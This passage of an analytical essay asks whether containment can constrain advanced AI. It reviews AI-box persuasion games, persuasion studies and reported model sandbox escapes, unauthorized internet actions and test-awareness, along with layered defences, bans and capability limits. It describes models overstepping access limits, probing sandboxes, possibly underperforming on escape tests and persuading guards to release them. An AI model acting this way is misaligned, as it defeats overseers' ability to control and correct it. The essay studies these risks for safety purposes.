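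Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons, could not improve itself without human oversight, and might have to record how it used its computing power. Otherwise it could use its earnings to become strong enough to win a war against humans. They admit that a delayed war against a stronger AI could be worse for people than an early one that people had some chance of winning. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model war is practically certain without rights. If an AI without rights would in fact remain controllable, or wouldn't want to attack, giving it wealth might create a new danger.

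In their view, an AI that could easily defeat people and had no use for their work would have no reason to cooperate. They don't assume that every superintelligence would be like this. But under Yudkowsky's design rule, designers must consider what happens if one is, and neither the threats nor the contracts would constrain it. A designer can still value trade as a fallback for weaker AIs.

### Whether force would be wrong

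Even if people can coerce an AI, they may have a moral reason not to. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, highlights an argument by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) that AI safety and AI welfare are in tension. Safety researchers might confine an AI, watch everything it does, deceive it in tests, change its goals or delete it. Treating an innocent person this way would be seriously wrong, and it may also be wrong to treat an AI this way if its life can go well or badly for it.

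In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) argues that near-future AIs may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them. He has the same concern about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding some of its actions and penalizing others. He calls the conflict with safety "partial", and it does depend on how the AI is controlled. Confinement need not bother an AI that has no wish to leave, but a threat deters an AI only if carrying it out would make things worse by the AI's own standards.

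Nobody knows whether any AI has experiences. MINT reports estimates of at least a 4.5% probability that a conscious AI existed in 2025, rising to 50% by 2050. Even a low probability is not enough to dismiss concern about AI suffering, because companies can run many copies. If a million copies each had a 5% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number able to suffer would be 50,000.

The usual reply is that safety measures may be justified because people are also uncertain about the danger. Health officials sometimes quarantine travellers who have done nothing wrong and are probably not infected, because one infected traveller could start an epidemic. Officials can accept that quarantine harms these travellers and still impose it. Similarly, people could confine an AI that might matter morally if they had no safer way to find out whether it was dangerous. But quarantine is acceptable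 partly because officials make it as short and comfortable as they can. By the same reasoning, operators should save an AI to disk instead of deleting it, avoid threats when confinement is enough, and relax the restrictions if they learn that it is safe.

A comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* summarizes Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, as arguing that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. For example, an AI that seized power to find prime numbers would have no reason to treat other AIs kindly.

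Salib and Goldstein think their proposal avoids much of the uncertainty, because contracts depend on how an AI behaves, not on whether it is conscious. An AI that does have welfare could use its earnings for whatever is good for it. But they would deny AIs any general right to privacy, or to copy or improve themselves, since each could make people less safe. Safety and welfare would therefore still conflict for an AI that cared about those freedoms.

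Aligning an AI avoids the need to threaten it but doesn't entirely avoid the moral objection, because the makers have still chosen what another being will want. Parents who raised a child to want only to serve them would wrong the child even if they never used force. The welfare of AIs is therefore a reason to limit threats and painful restrictions, but it can't by itself show that designers should put all their effort into alignment.

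## What experience with people and current AI shows

Nobody has tried to confine or threaten a superintelligence, so the evidence on whether force would constrain one comes from people and weaker AIs. People have played a confined AI in games, and real AIs have got past barriers that their makers expected to stop them.

### The gatekeeper games

In 2002, Yudkowsky offered to play the part of a boxed AI for people who were sure that no argument could make them release one. He and a volunteer gatekeeper would exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

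After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. Accepting a blueprint for a machine that would obviously set the AI free doesn't count either. These rules make the game harder in some respects than a real AI's task, because a person like Alice could do great harm without agreeing to release anything.

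Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and decide alone. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here it is", which counts as providing one within the game. If the gatekeeper tests the cure, the AI player decides the result. But the gatekeeper can keep refusing without giving a reason, even after losing every argument.

Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from dismissing a winning argument as one that wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also stops anyone from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in. He may have found the argument convincing, or he may have been tired. He may even have decided that a published defeat would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. That last reason would apply only in a game, because releasing a real AI would cause the disaster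 he wanted to warn people about.

People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The gatekeeper who lost later wrote that he had tried not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win. He also still supported boxing, even though he had been persuaded to release a pretend AI.

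Yudkowsky therefore won three of five games. This result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, but they weren't. After the first two games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but the later players were mostly curious and could afford to lose. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

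Other people have repeated the game. Tuxedage's LessWrong post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one game he played as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. He also changed the rules to make the gatekeeper pay attention, since the original ones let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later account by a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers who just refuse for two hours have little to write about, so published accounts probably overstate how often the AI player wins.

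A person typing for an evening persuaded a few gatekeepers who had said that nothing could make them release the AI. A designer therefore shouldn't treat a guard's confidence as evidence that he will hold out. A superintelligence could presumably do at least as well as Yudkowsky, but matching him would mean persuading only some gatekeepers, since two of his five refused. Showing that it would persuade all of them takes a further argument about what greater intelligence adds. The games also leave out an obvious precaution, giving no single person the power to release the AI. Yudkowsky suggested that others test a variant with a committee of gatekeepers.

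### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured how persuasive real AIs are with much larger groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a conversation with an AI moved them by about nine points on average. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, they estimated an effect of about sixteen points, or twenty-six among people who had disagreed at the start.

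The experiments also compared models of different sizes, and using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, a gain of ten points from size alone would take about two million times as much computing power. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it which strategy to use, had larger effects. This is evidence against the idea that persuasion becomes irresistible as models grow, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman persuasion. But all these models were well short of superintelligence, and the trend might not continue.

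The most persuasive models worked mainly by making many factual claims, and they became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Ten new facts may sway a voter who hasn't thought much about an issue, but a gatekeeper knows what he is guarding, and his employers can warn him that the AI may be making things up.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people an online quiz and paid them for correct answers. A persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz taker towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When the persuader pushed the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with the AI and 35% with the human. The AI's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with having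 no persuader.

This is closer to a gatekeeper's position, because the quiz takers lost money when they gave in. But they didn't know the answers, and the persuader was sometimes right, so listening made sense. A gatekeeper has a standing instruction that covers whatever the AI might tell him, so he doesn't need to decide whether a particular argument is sound.

An AI can also shift a person's opinion without changing what they do. Suppose a guard's willingness to release an AI is 5 out of 100, and he will act only at 90. Raising it by 16 points, to 21, would show up as a large effect in a survey, but he still wouldn't release the AI.

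Averages can also hide the few people who are easiest to persuade, and they matter most when an AI talks to many people. If only one person in 200 would give in, an AI that tried 500 people would have a 92% chance of persuading at least one. A company can avoid this by letting its AI talk to very few people, but then the AI is much less useful.

The experiments lasted minutes, while a boxed AI might work with the same guard for months, learn what he wants and earn his trust by being useful. Intelligence services have recruited officials who had sworn to keep secrets, often after getting to know them over a long time, so even ordinary people can sometimes overcome a firm commitment through patient persuasion. Nobody has tested a trained guard against an AI for that long. The experiments therefore support keeping guards' contact with an AI short and requiring several approvals, but a designer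 can't use them to estimate how often a guard would fail.

### Flaws in software

An AI that can't persuade its guard might look for a side channel or a bug in the software that confines it. Current AIs are much better at this than at persuasion.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's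 deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

People have maintained PHP since the 1990s, and it still contained two critical flaws, so a long record of heavy use is weak evidence that software has no such flaws. However, the AI-assisted audits found the flaws for people who wanted to fix them, and the fixes came out before any known mass attack. Most of the danger came from the delay in installing the fixes, because a fix protects only the sites that install it, and millions of separate owners had to do so.

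The builders of a box are in a better position than the owners of all those websites. They have only one system to repair, and they can leave the AI switched off until they have finished. They can also use AI to search the box for flaws before putting anything dangerous inside, but the AI doing the search will usually be weaker than the one they plan to confine.

Tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggest how many flaws a weaker searcher misses. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested two models on 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, missing about 190, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, missing about 342. A security firm also told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm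 tested.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser, which Pogorelec also describes, is more informative because those flaws were new. Mozilla has searched Firefox for flaws with a series of Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, on his measures of discovery. If Firefox were a box built to contain an AI, and Mozilla had checked it with the older model, the newer model would still have had many flaws to use.

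This supports Yudkowsky's advice not to count on containment that looks sound to its builders. But a program has a finite number of flaws, and that number grows with its size. A browser has millions of lines of code and has to open whatever a stranger's website sends it. The software that confines an AI can be far smaller, and its builders can use computer-checked proofs to show that the critical parts are correct. A stronger AI would then have few places to find something they missed, apart from the hardware and the proofs' assumptions.

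### Real escapes

Companies already rely on isolated environments when they train and test their models. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet, though the company had tried to prevent this. OpenAI's monitoring system detected it. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after investigating and strengthening its safeguards.

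*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that by late October the company had decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training.

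According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company continually tests the containment with its own strongest models. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) adds in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that output from frontier research also stops if the central system breaks down. This is a good design because the output doesn't continue when the system meant to stop it has failed.

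Whether 35 seconds is quick enough depends on how fast the AI thinks. A model that thought thirty times faster than a person could do about seventeen minutes' worth of human thinking in that time. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, it could do more than a year's worth. The delay is reasonable for present models but might be useless against the AI that Yudkowsky told designers to assume. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't guarantee its isolation will hold against a more capable model.

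The September escape is evidence for both sides. A model that wasn't a superintelligence got past a barrier that OpenAI had every reason to make work. But people noticed, stopped the model and improved the barrier. The fallbacks behind the barrier worked because the model's access was limited and it couldn't prevent OpenAI from stopping it. OpenAI also treated the escape as an emergency, much as Arbital recommends, and halted other work until it had dealt with the problem.

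Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that owners will confine a profitable AI. The OpenAI case doesn't really test this, because a model in training has no customers yet.

Anthropic had its own incidents during the summer. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured system connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. That model had permission to be online, so it did not have to bypass any restrictions to get there.

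Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour, including "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either better isolation or a model that stopped when it realized it had reached a real system would have prevented the three earlier incidents. In the Institute's test, the only safeguard was the model's own restraint, which wasn't enough. These cases are therefore a problem for anyone who wants to rely only on isolation or only on a model's goals.

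They also show that an AI can cross a boundary without hating its makers or wanting freedom. A model trying to finish an ordinary task may treat the boundary as one more obstacle, as Russell's robot would disable its off-switch to fetch the coffee.

### Less able to escape, or less inclined?

Anthropic also gives its models routine tasks in a sandbox with a deliberate, obvious weakness, and records whether they use credentials or files from outside it. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

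Sandbox escapes fell because the newer models were less inclined to exploit the sandbox's weakness. Stronger containment can't explain the fall, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and neither can a loss of skill, since Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding flaws. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) accordingly describes the result as a lower tendency to escape. The test therefore measures the models' alignment rather than the strength of the sandbox.

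*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) examines such behaviour using Siren, an Anthropic test in which something outside a weakened sandbox would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there, they behaved in misaligned ways much less often than earlier models did. Most of the improvement is in this later behaviour.

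Simple measures cut by up to 96% how often the models reached outside the sandbox. A reduction of that size would bring a rate of one in three down to about 1.3%. The measures included telling the model the sandbox's purpose and rules, giving it a way to report weaknesses in the sandbox, and using auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run.

Only auto mode is an external constraint. A description of the rules works because the model is disposed to follow them, and a hostile AI would never use a tool for reporting weaknesses. The description and the tool are both cooperative safeguards of the kind Yudkowsky wanted for mature AIs. They work on Anthropic's current models, but because they depend on cooperation, their success isn't evidence that force would work on an AI that refuses to cooperate.

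Even 3.1% isn't a small rate for an AI that people use constantly. If a model faced 100 independent temptations like those in the test, it would have about a 96% chance of giving in at least once. Such temptations are probably rarer in real work, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, but companies run these models on enormous numbers of tasks.

The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without behaving better because of it, but if it behaved well only when it thought someone was checking,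 the rate of bad behaviour in tests would fall without any change in what it would do unobserved.

To help settle this, operators could give the model ordinary work in a strong sandbox, with a weakness that leads only to a second sandbox, and watch what it does when it detects no sign of a test. They would have to make the situation convincing, which becomes harder as the model gets better at detecting details.

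### From weaker AIs to stronger ones

Suppose builders order an AI to try as hard as it can to escape from a box, and it fails 1,000 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the builders can be about 95% confident that its chance of success is below 0.3% per attempt, because an AI with a 0.3% chance would fail all 1,000 attempts only about 5% of the time. But this figure applies only to the AI they tested. A more capable one might succeed on its first attempt by a method the weaker one never tried.

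If a weak AI gets out of a box, a stronger one that wanted to leave could very probably get out of it too. So tests on weak AIs can show that a box is bad much more easily than they can show that it is good enough for a superintelligence. This supports the design rule, which requires only a real doubt that the constraints would hold.

This evidence gives less support to the factual claim, because that claim covers every box anyone might build. The known escapes depended on mistakes in particular systems, and engineers can correct mistakes. A hundred more escapes like these would show that people build boxes carelessly, and perhaps always will, but not that a superintelligence could get through the yes-or-no gate.

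Someone who thinks advanced AI can be forcibly constrained could get better evidence by testing increasingly capable AIs on the same unchanged containment system. If their success rate stayed at zero while their other abilities grew enormously, this would suggest that the system had no weakness that a more capable AI could find, while a rising rate would suggest the opposite. The AIs would have to be trying their best to escape, so tests of inclination such as Siren wouldn't provide this evidence. OpenAI's practice of testing its strongest models against its own containment could. The results would be most convincing for a simple system, because repeated repairs to a complicated one would make it hard to compare different AIs' results.

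Extending any such trend to a superintelligence assumes that nothing important changes along the way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways this assumption could fail. Abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and models might already have hidden abilities stronger than the company believes. An AI that deliberately did badly in escape tests would produce a flat trend that was falsely reassuring.

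The list of known incidents is also incomplete. People can cite the same detected escapes as evidence that monitoring works or that containment fails, but the list leaves out escapes nobody noticed and times when containment held. Calculating a failure rate would require counting those too.

Evidence about what AIs are inclined to do has a similar limit. The fall from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 shows that developers can quickly change how models behave at a boundary, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make AIs safe through their goals. But the fall doesn't show that the change would last in an AI that understood its training well enough to tell which behaviour its developers were rewarding.

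In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. It is more confident in its safeguards against misalignment it already knows about, which it can watch for. The safeguards are therefore least dependable against an AI that has the wrong goals and hides them, which is the kind of AI Yudkowsky told designers to plan for.

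## What the assumption costs, and the case for partial reliance

Assuming that force can't hold an advanced AI can make a design somewhat less safe. This is missing from the argument that designers should make the assumption as a precaution, because nobody knows whether it is true. According to that argument, a designer who wrongly trusts containment may lose everything, which is far worse than the effort wasted if the assumption is wrong.

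Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that assumptions can be too conservative to design for, but he hoped that meeting his own would take little extra work. For example, he wanted an AI's good goals to survive even if radiation flipped bits in its memory, and he thought a self-modifying AI could write the error-tolerant code itself. Error tolerance would also be a useful test, because goals that a few flipped bits could ruin would be unlikely to survive the AI's redesign of its own mind.

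Designing without force is also a useful test, but it has turned out to be difficult. It requires alignment, and MIRI now expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like their present methods. A designer who follows the rule may therefore have nothing she is allowed to build, which is safe as long as everyone else waits too.

### Some safety or complete safety

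In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox, writing with Sotala, described the plan of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (SI) as developing a complete theory of friendly AI and then building a friendly AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Fox and Sotala doubted that others would wait. The institute's researchers had told Fox that "strap-on safety", meaning protection added to an AI that wasn't designed for it, can't work.

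Fox saw no reason to think the institute would finish first. Teams willing to use imperfect methods would be faster, so the first general AI would probably be a messy system built without the theory. If the people most worried about safety refused to work on imperfect protections, none might be ready when it arrived. Fox wanted them to develop some, possibly including boxes for use before an intelligence explosion.

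He compared the options with rough numbers. If complete safety has a 10% chance of success, he would prefer a method with a 40% chance of being ready and, if ready, a 40% chance of being safe, which gives a 16% chance of a good outcome. He added that even a perfect theory would need the same protections, because its proofs might contain mistakes and its builders would have to make compromises to turn it into a working program.

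Yudkowsky replied that people who think an imperfect method has a 40% chance of working may have no chance at all. He was thinking of an AI that changes itself a billion times. Even if each change has only an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of spoiling its goals, the chance that the goals survive all billion changes is about one in 22,000. In his view, designers notice problems like this only if they hold themselves to a higher standard than "it might work".

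His calculation applies to an AI that rewrites itself without anyone checking the results. Companies now train a new model every few months and test it before release, which gives them fewer chances to fail and more time to notice a mistake. As AIs take over more of the research, conditions will move closer to those he described. His complaint about guesswork applies in either case. If Fox's imperfect method gave a 20% chance of safety instead of 40%, its total would fall to 8%, and aiming for complete safety would be the better bet.

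Fox accepted that aiming for complete safety could be right if a hard takeoff were certain to follow the first general AI, and that a small institute might do best to specialize in theory and leave practical safeguards to the teams building AIs. The priority claim could therefore be good advice for one institute but bad for the whole field. He did not dispute the design rule, because he never suggested that a team able to make an AI safe without a box should settle for less.

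### What a second layer adds

One commenter on Fox's post recommended several layers of security, so that an error in one wouldn't defeat the whole system. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a single flaw that defeated every layer at once. The first commenter thought this credited the AI with magical powers, and pointed out that getting past two layers can't be more likely than getting past one of them.

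Suppose an AI's goals go wrong in 10% of cases, and its box fails in half of those. Then even this mediocre box cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%.

However, if whatever gives the AI bad goals also makes the box fail, the risk stays near 10%. This could happen if the same team designs both and misunderstands how the AI thinks. The box could also add nothing if the only dangerous AIs that reach it are those able to defeat it. Suppose ten AIs in every hundred have bad goals, and five of these are good at deception. Tests of their goals catch the five poor deceivers, whom the guards would have caught as well. The five good deceivers pass the tests and then deceive the guards. Disaster therefore happens in 5% of cases with or without the box.

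Trust in the box may also make designers careless. If goals then go wrong in 20% of cases instead of 10%, a box that fails half the time leaves the risk at 10%, the same as with no box. A more reliable box can offset more carelessness. If the box failed only one time in ten, goals would have to go wrong every time before the risk returned to 10%, whereas if it failed nine times in ten, an increase from 10% to just over 11% would be enough.

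Careful designers can lose the benefit too, if the box leads their employer to run an AI that would otherwise have stayed off. If the company would have refused a 10% risk but accepts the 5% risk that remains with the box, the box has raised the danger from zero to 5%. A third commenter understood Yudkowsky to be making a similar point, that extra defences make an AI with badly designed goals somewhat safer, but not enough to justify building it.

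The design rule helps preserve the benefit of the box, because designers have less excuse for carelessness if they must approve an AI's goals as though there were no box and add the box only afterwards. The company also can't use the box as a reason to run an AI that failed the first review. People will still know the box is there, so the rule works best if those who approve the goals don't answer to those who want to use the AI.

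Yudkowsky valued extra layers mainly for their warnings. He wrote that they give people a chance to discover that an approach is unsafe "early enough that you can still give up on it". He feared that people would instead fix the fault they had found, declare the AI safe and carry on. If each fix only stops the warnings, they may end up with an AI that is dangerous in a way the layers can't detect.

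### Constraint for a limited time

Several writers accept that force would eventually fail against a superintelligence but still want to use it before then. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that controlling what an AI can do is at best a temporary aid, because people will have to get a superintelligence's motives right at some point unless they plan to keep it confined forever.

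In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had already examined oracles, AIs restricted to answering questions. They studied oracles because making an unrestricted AI safe had proved harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. This supports using an oracle in place of a more powerful design, but not building one when the alternative is to build nothing.

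James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy give a more specific reason for boxing in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Careful developers will want to test an AI before they use it, but testing a capable AI may be dangerous if its goals are unknown, so they need somewhere to run the tests. A box used in this way supports alignment, because developers can find and correct bad goals before the AI has access to anything important.

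Testing also limits how long the box has to last. A box with a 0.1% chance of failing each day would probably fail within two years, but it has only about a 3% chance of failing during a 30-day test. That is far too high if failure would kill everyone, but it may be acceptable if people could recapture the AI. The shorter period helps less if the AI would find any fatal flaw on the first day.

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin thinks boxing is a poor solution by itself but could stop some hostile AIs as an additional measure. This is enough to reject the priority claim, since a safeguard doesn't have to stop every AI to be worth building.

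Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, goes further and puts containment before alignment, arguing that people can't steer a system they can't control. This order makes sense for an AI still in development, because people can correct its goals only while they can still stop and retrain it. But it also means relying on containment while the AI's goals are still unreliable, which the design rule allows only if people could recover from an escape.

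Suleyman also treats containment as permanent. He writes in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity". He adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could do it. His requirement is much harder to meet than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's containment has to last only until people have something better.

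Yudkowsky's 2001 plan also included a temporary restraint. If an AI became able to improve itself explosively before its programmers were ready, he wanted them to ask it to hold off while they caught up. He called this a "controlled ascent", and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while it lasted. Unlike a box, a controlled ascent requires the AI to agree to wait. He doubted that any AI, friendly or not, would accept a permanent delay.

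### Constraint up to a limited ability

Builders could also use a box only for AIs below a certain level of ability. They would then have to notice when an AI was approaching that level. Suppose an AI's ability, measured by METR's time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months, and the builders test it every three months. Its horizon would grow nearly 1.8 times longer between tests. If the builders think their box can hold an AI with a horizon of 100 hours, they should stop using it for any AI that tests above about 56 hours. They would need a wider margin to allow for sudden jumps in ability or for an AI that deliberately did badly in the tests.

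The case for temporary constraint also depends on how the builders use the time they gain, not only on how strong the constraint is. Fox hoped that early AIs might help people work out how to make later ones safe, either as test subjects or as researchers. If a box gave people two years with such AIs and they spent the time making the AIs more capable, they would reach the limit of the box with the safety problem still unsolved and a more capable AI to contain.

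### From rejecting a ban to seeking a halt

People can limit how powerful an AI they have to constrain by agreeing not to build a stronger one. In 2001, Yudkowsky rejected this policy, which he called relinquishment. He thought proposals for what "we" should give up assumed a unity that humanity doesn't have. Even if most countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving until countries outside the ban could build it, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses, before he would believe it could give up computing.

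He also thought that a failed ban would be worse than no ban, because it would drive projects into secrecy, make it harder to spread the theory of friendly AI, and favour developers who cared less about safety. Delay was also dangerous, because more computing power would be available when someone finally built an AI, and the takeoff would be faster.

To show how people misjudge such choices, he compared two invented policies. One carries a 20% risk of destroying humanity. The other has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger completely and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk. The second policy's total risk is 85.5%, but it may appeal to people because it offers some hope of complete safety. It would need about a 78% chance of success to match the first policy's risk.

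MIRI now seeks an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It believes that people can still avert catastrophe through "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". This reverses Yudkowsky's earlier position on policy but is consistent with the same way of comparing risks. If going ahead carries a 90% risk of catastrophe, and so does a failed halt, then even a 5% chance of success makes attempting a halt the better choice. The disagreement is then mainly about how dangerous it is to go ahead, and whether a failed halt would make matters worse.

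Some of Yudkowsky's practical objections have also become weaker. The enormous data centres that train leading AIs are easier to find than a programmer in a basement. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon discussed possible tools, including chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. In 2001, Yudkowsky doubted that a court could ever verify whether programmers had made an AI friendly. An inspector enforcing a halt has a simpler job, because she only has to find out whether a large training run is under way.

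But his point about computing power still matters, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AIs with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 216 data centres today would need one in three years. A lasting halt would therefore have to slow research into training methods as well as restrict chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

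The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. In a hard takeoff, there might be no further warning, or it might come too late for a legislature to act.

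### The proposed ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it into law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban on precursors is the bill's safety margin, since a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late. As the article's title suggests, critics think the margin is so wide that it includes existing AIs.

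Supporters of such a ban don't need to claim that a superintelligence can't be contained. They can accept that a very good box might hold one and still refuse to depend on it. Their argument needs only the design rule and the premise that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe without force. Similarly, if an engineer must not build a bridge that would collapse without its temporary supports, and she doesn't know how to build any other kind, she must not build the bridge.

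This argument supports a ban only until someone learns how to satisfy the rule. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a statement with roughly this condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A permanent ban would need a stronger argument, such as proof that nobody could ever verify an AI's goals.

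The priority claim isn't needed either. A ban would still permit weaker AIs, and people might want to box some of them. A ban also relies on force, though against companies and governments instead of a superintelligence. Someone can consistently believe that people could never contain a superintelligence and that inspectors could stop people from building one.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

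On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed a less strict approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

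This proposal makes partial reliance a policy. Below each limit, laboratories may depend on monitoring and other constraints, so the proposal doesn't enforce the design rule. It depends only on a weaker form of the factual claim, namely that people lose the ability to control an AI as it gets further ahead of them. It is incompatible with the priority claim because better safeguards would allow a laboratory to continue.

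The proposal is stricter than the design rule in one respect, because Altman and Brockman want people to keep the final decision as well as their lives. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An AI that would never hurt anyone, however powerful it was, would satisfy the design rule but could still exceed their limit. Yampolskiy's objection to an AI that sends its passenger to the gym rests on the same concern.

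Any such limit needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, among other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

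*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki wants developers not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AIs reaches a definite milestone. Davidmanheim objects that laboratories can't compare their scores directly, because their models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one divides the passage into 140 pieces and the other into 200, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.7. A limit set at an average loss of 0.8 would stop the second model but allow the first. Laboratories could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead.

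Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

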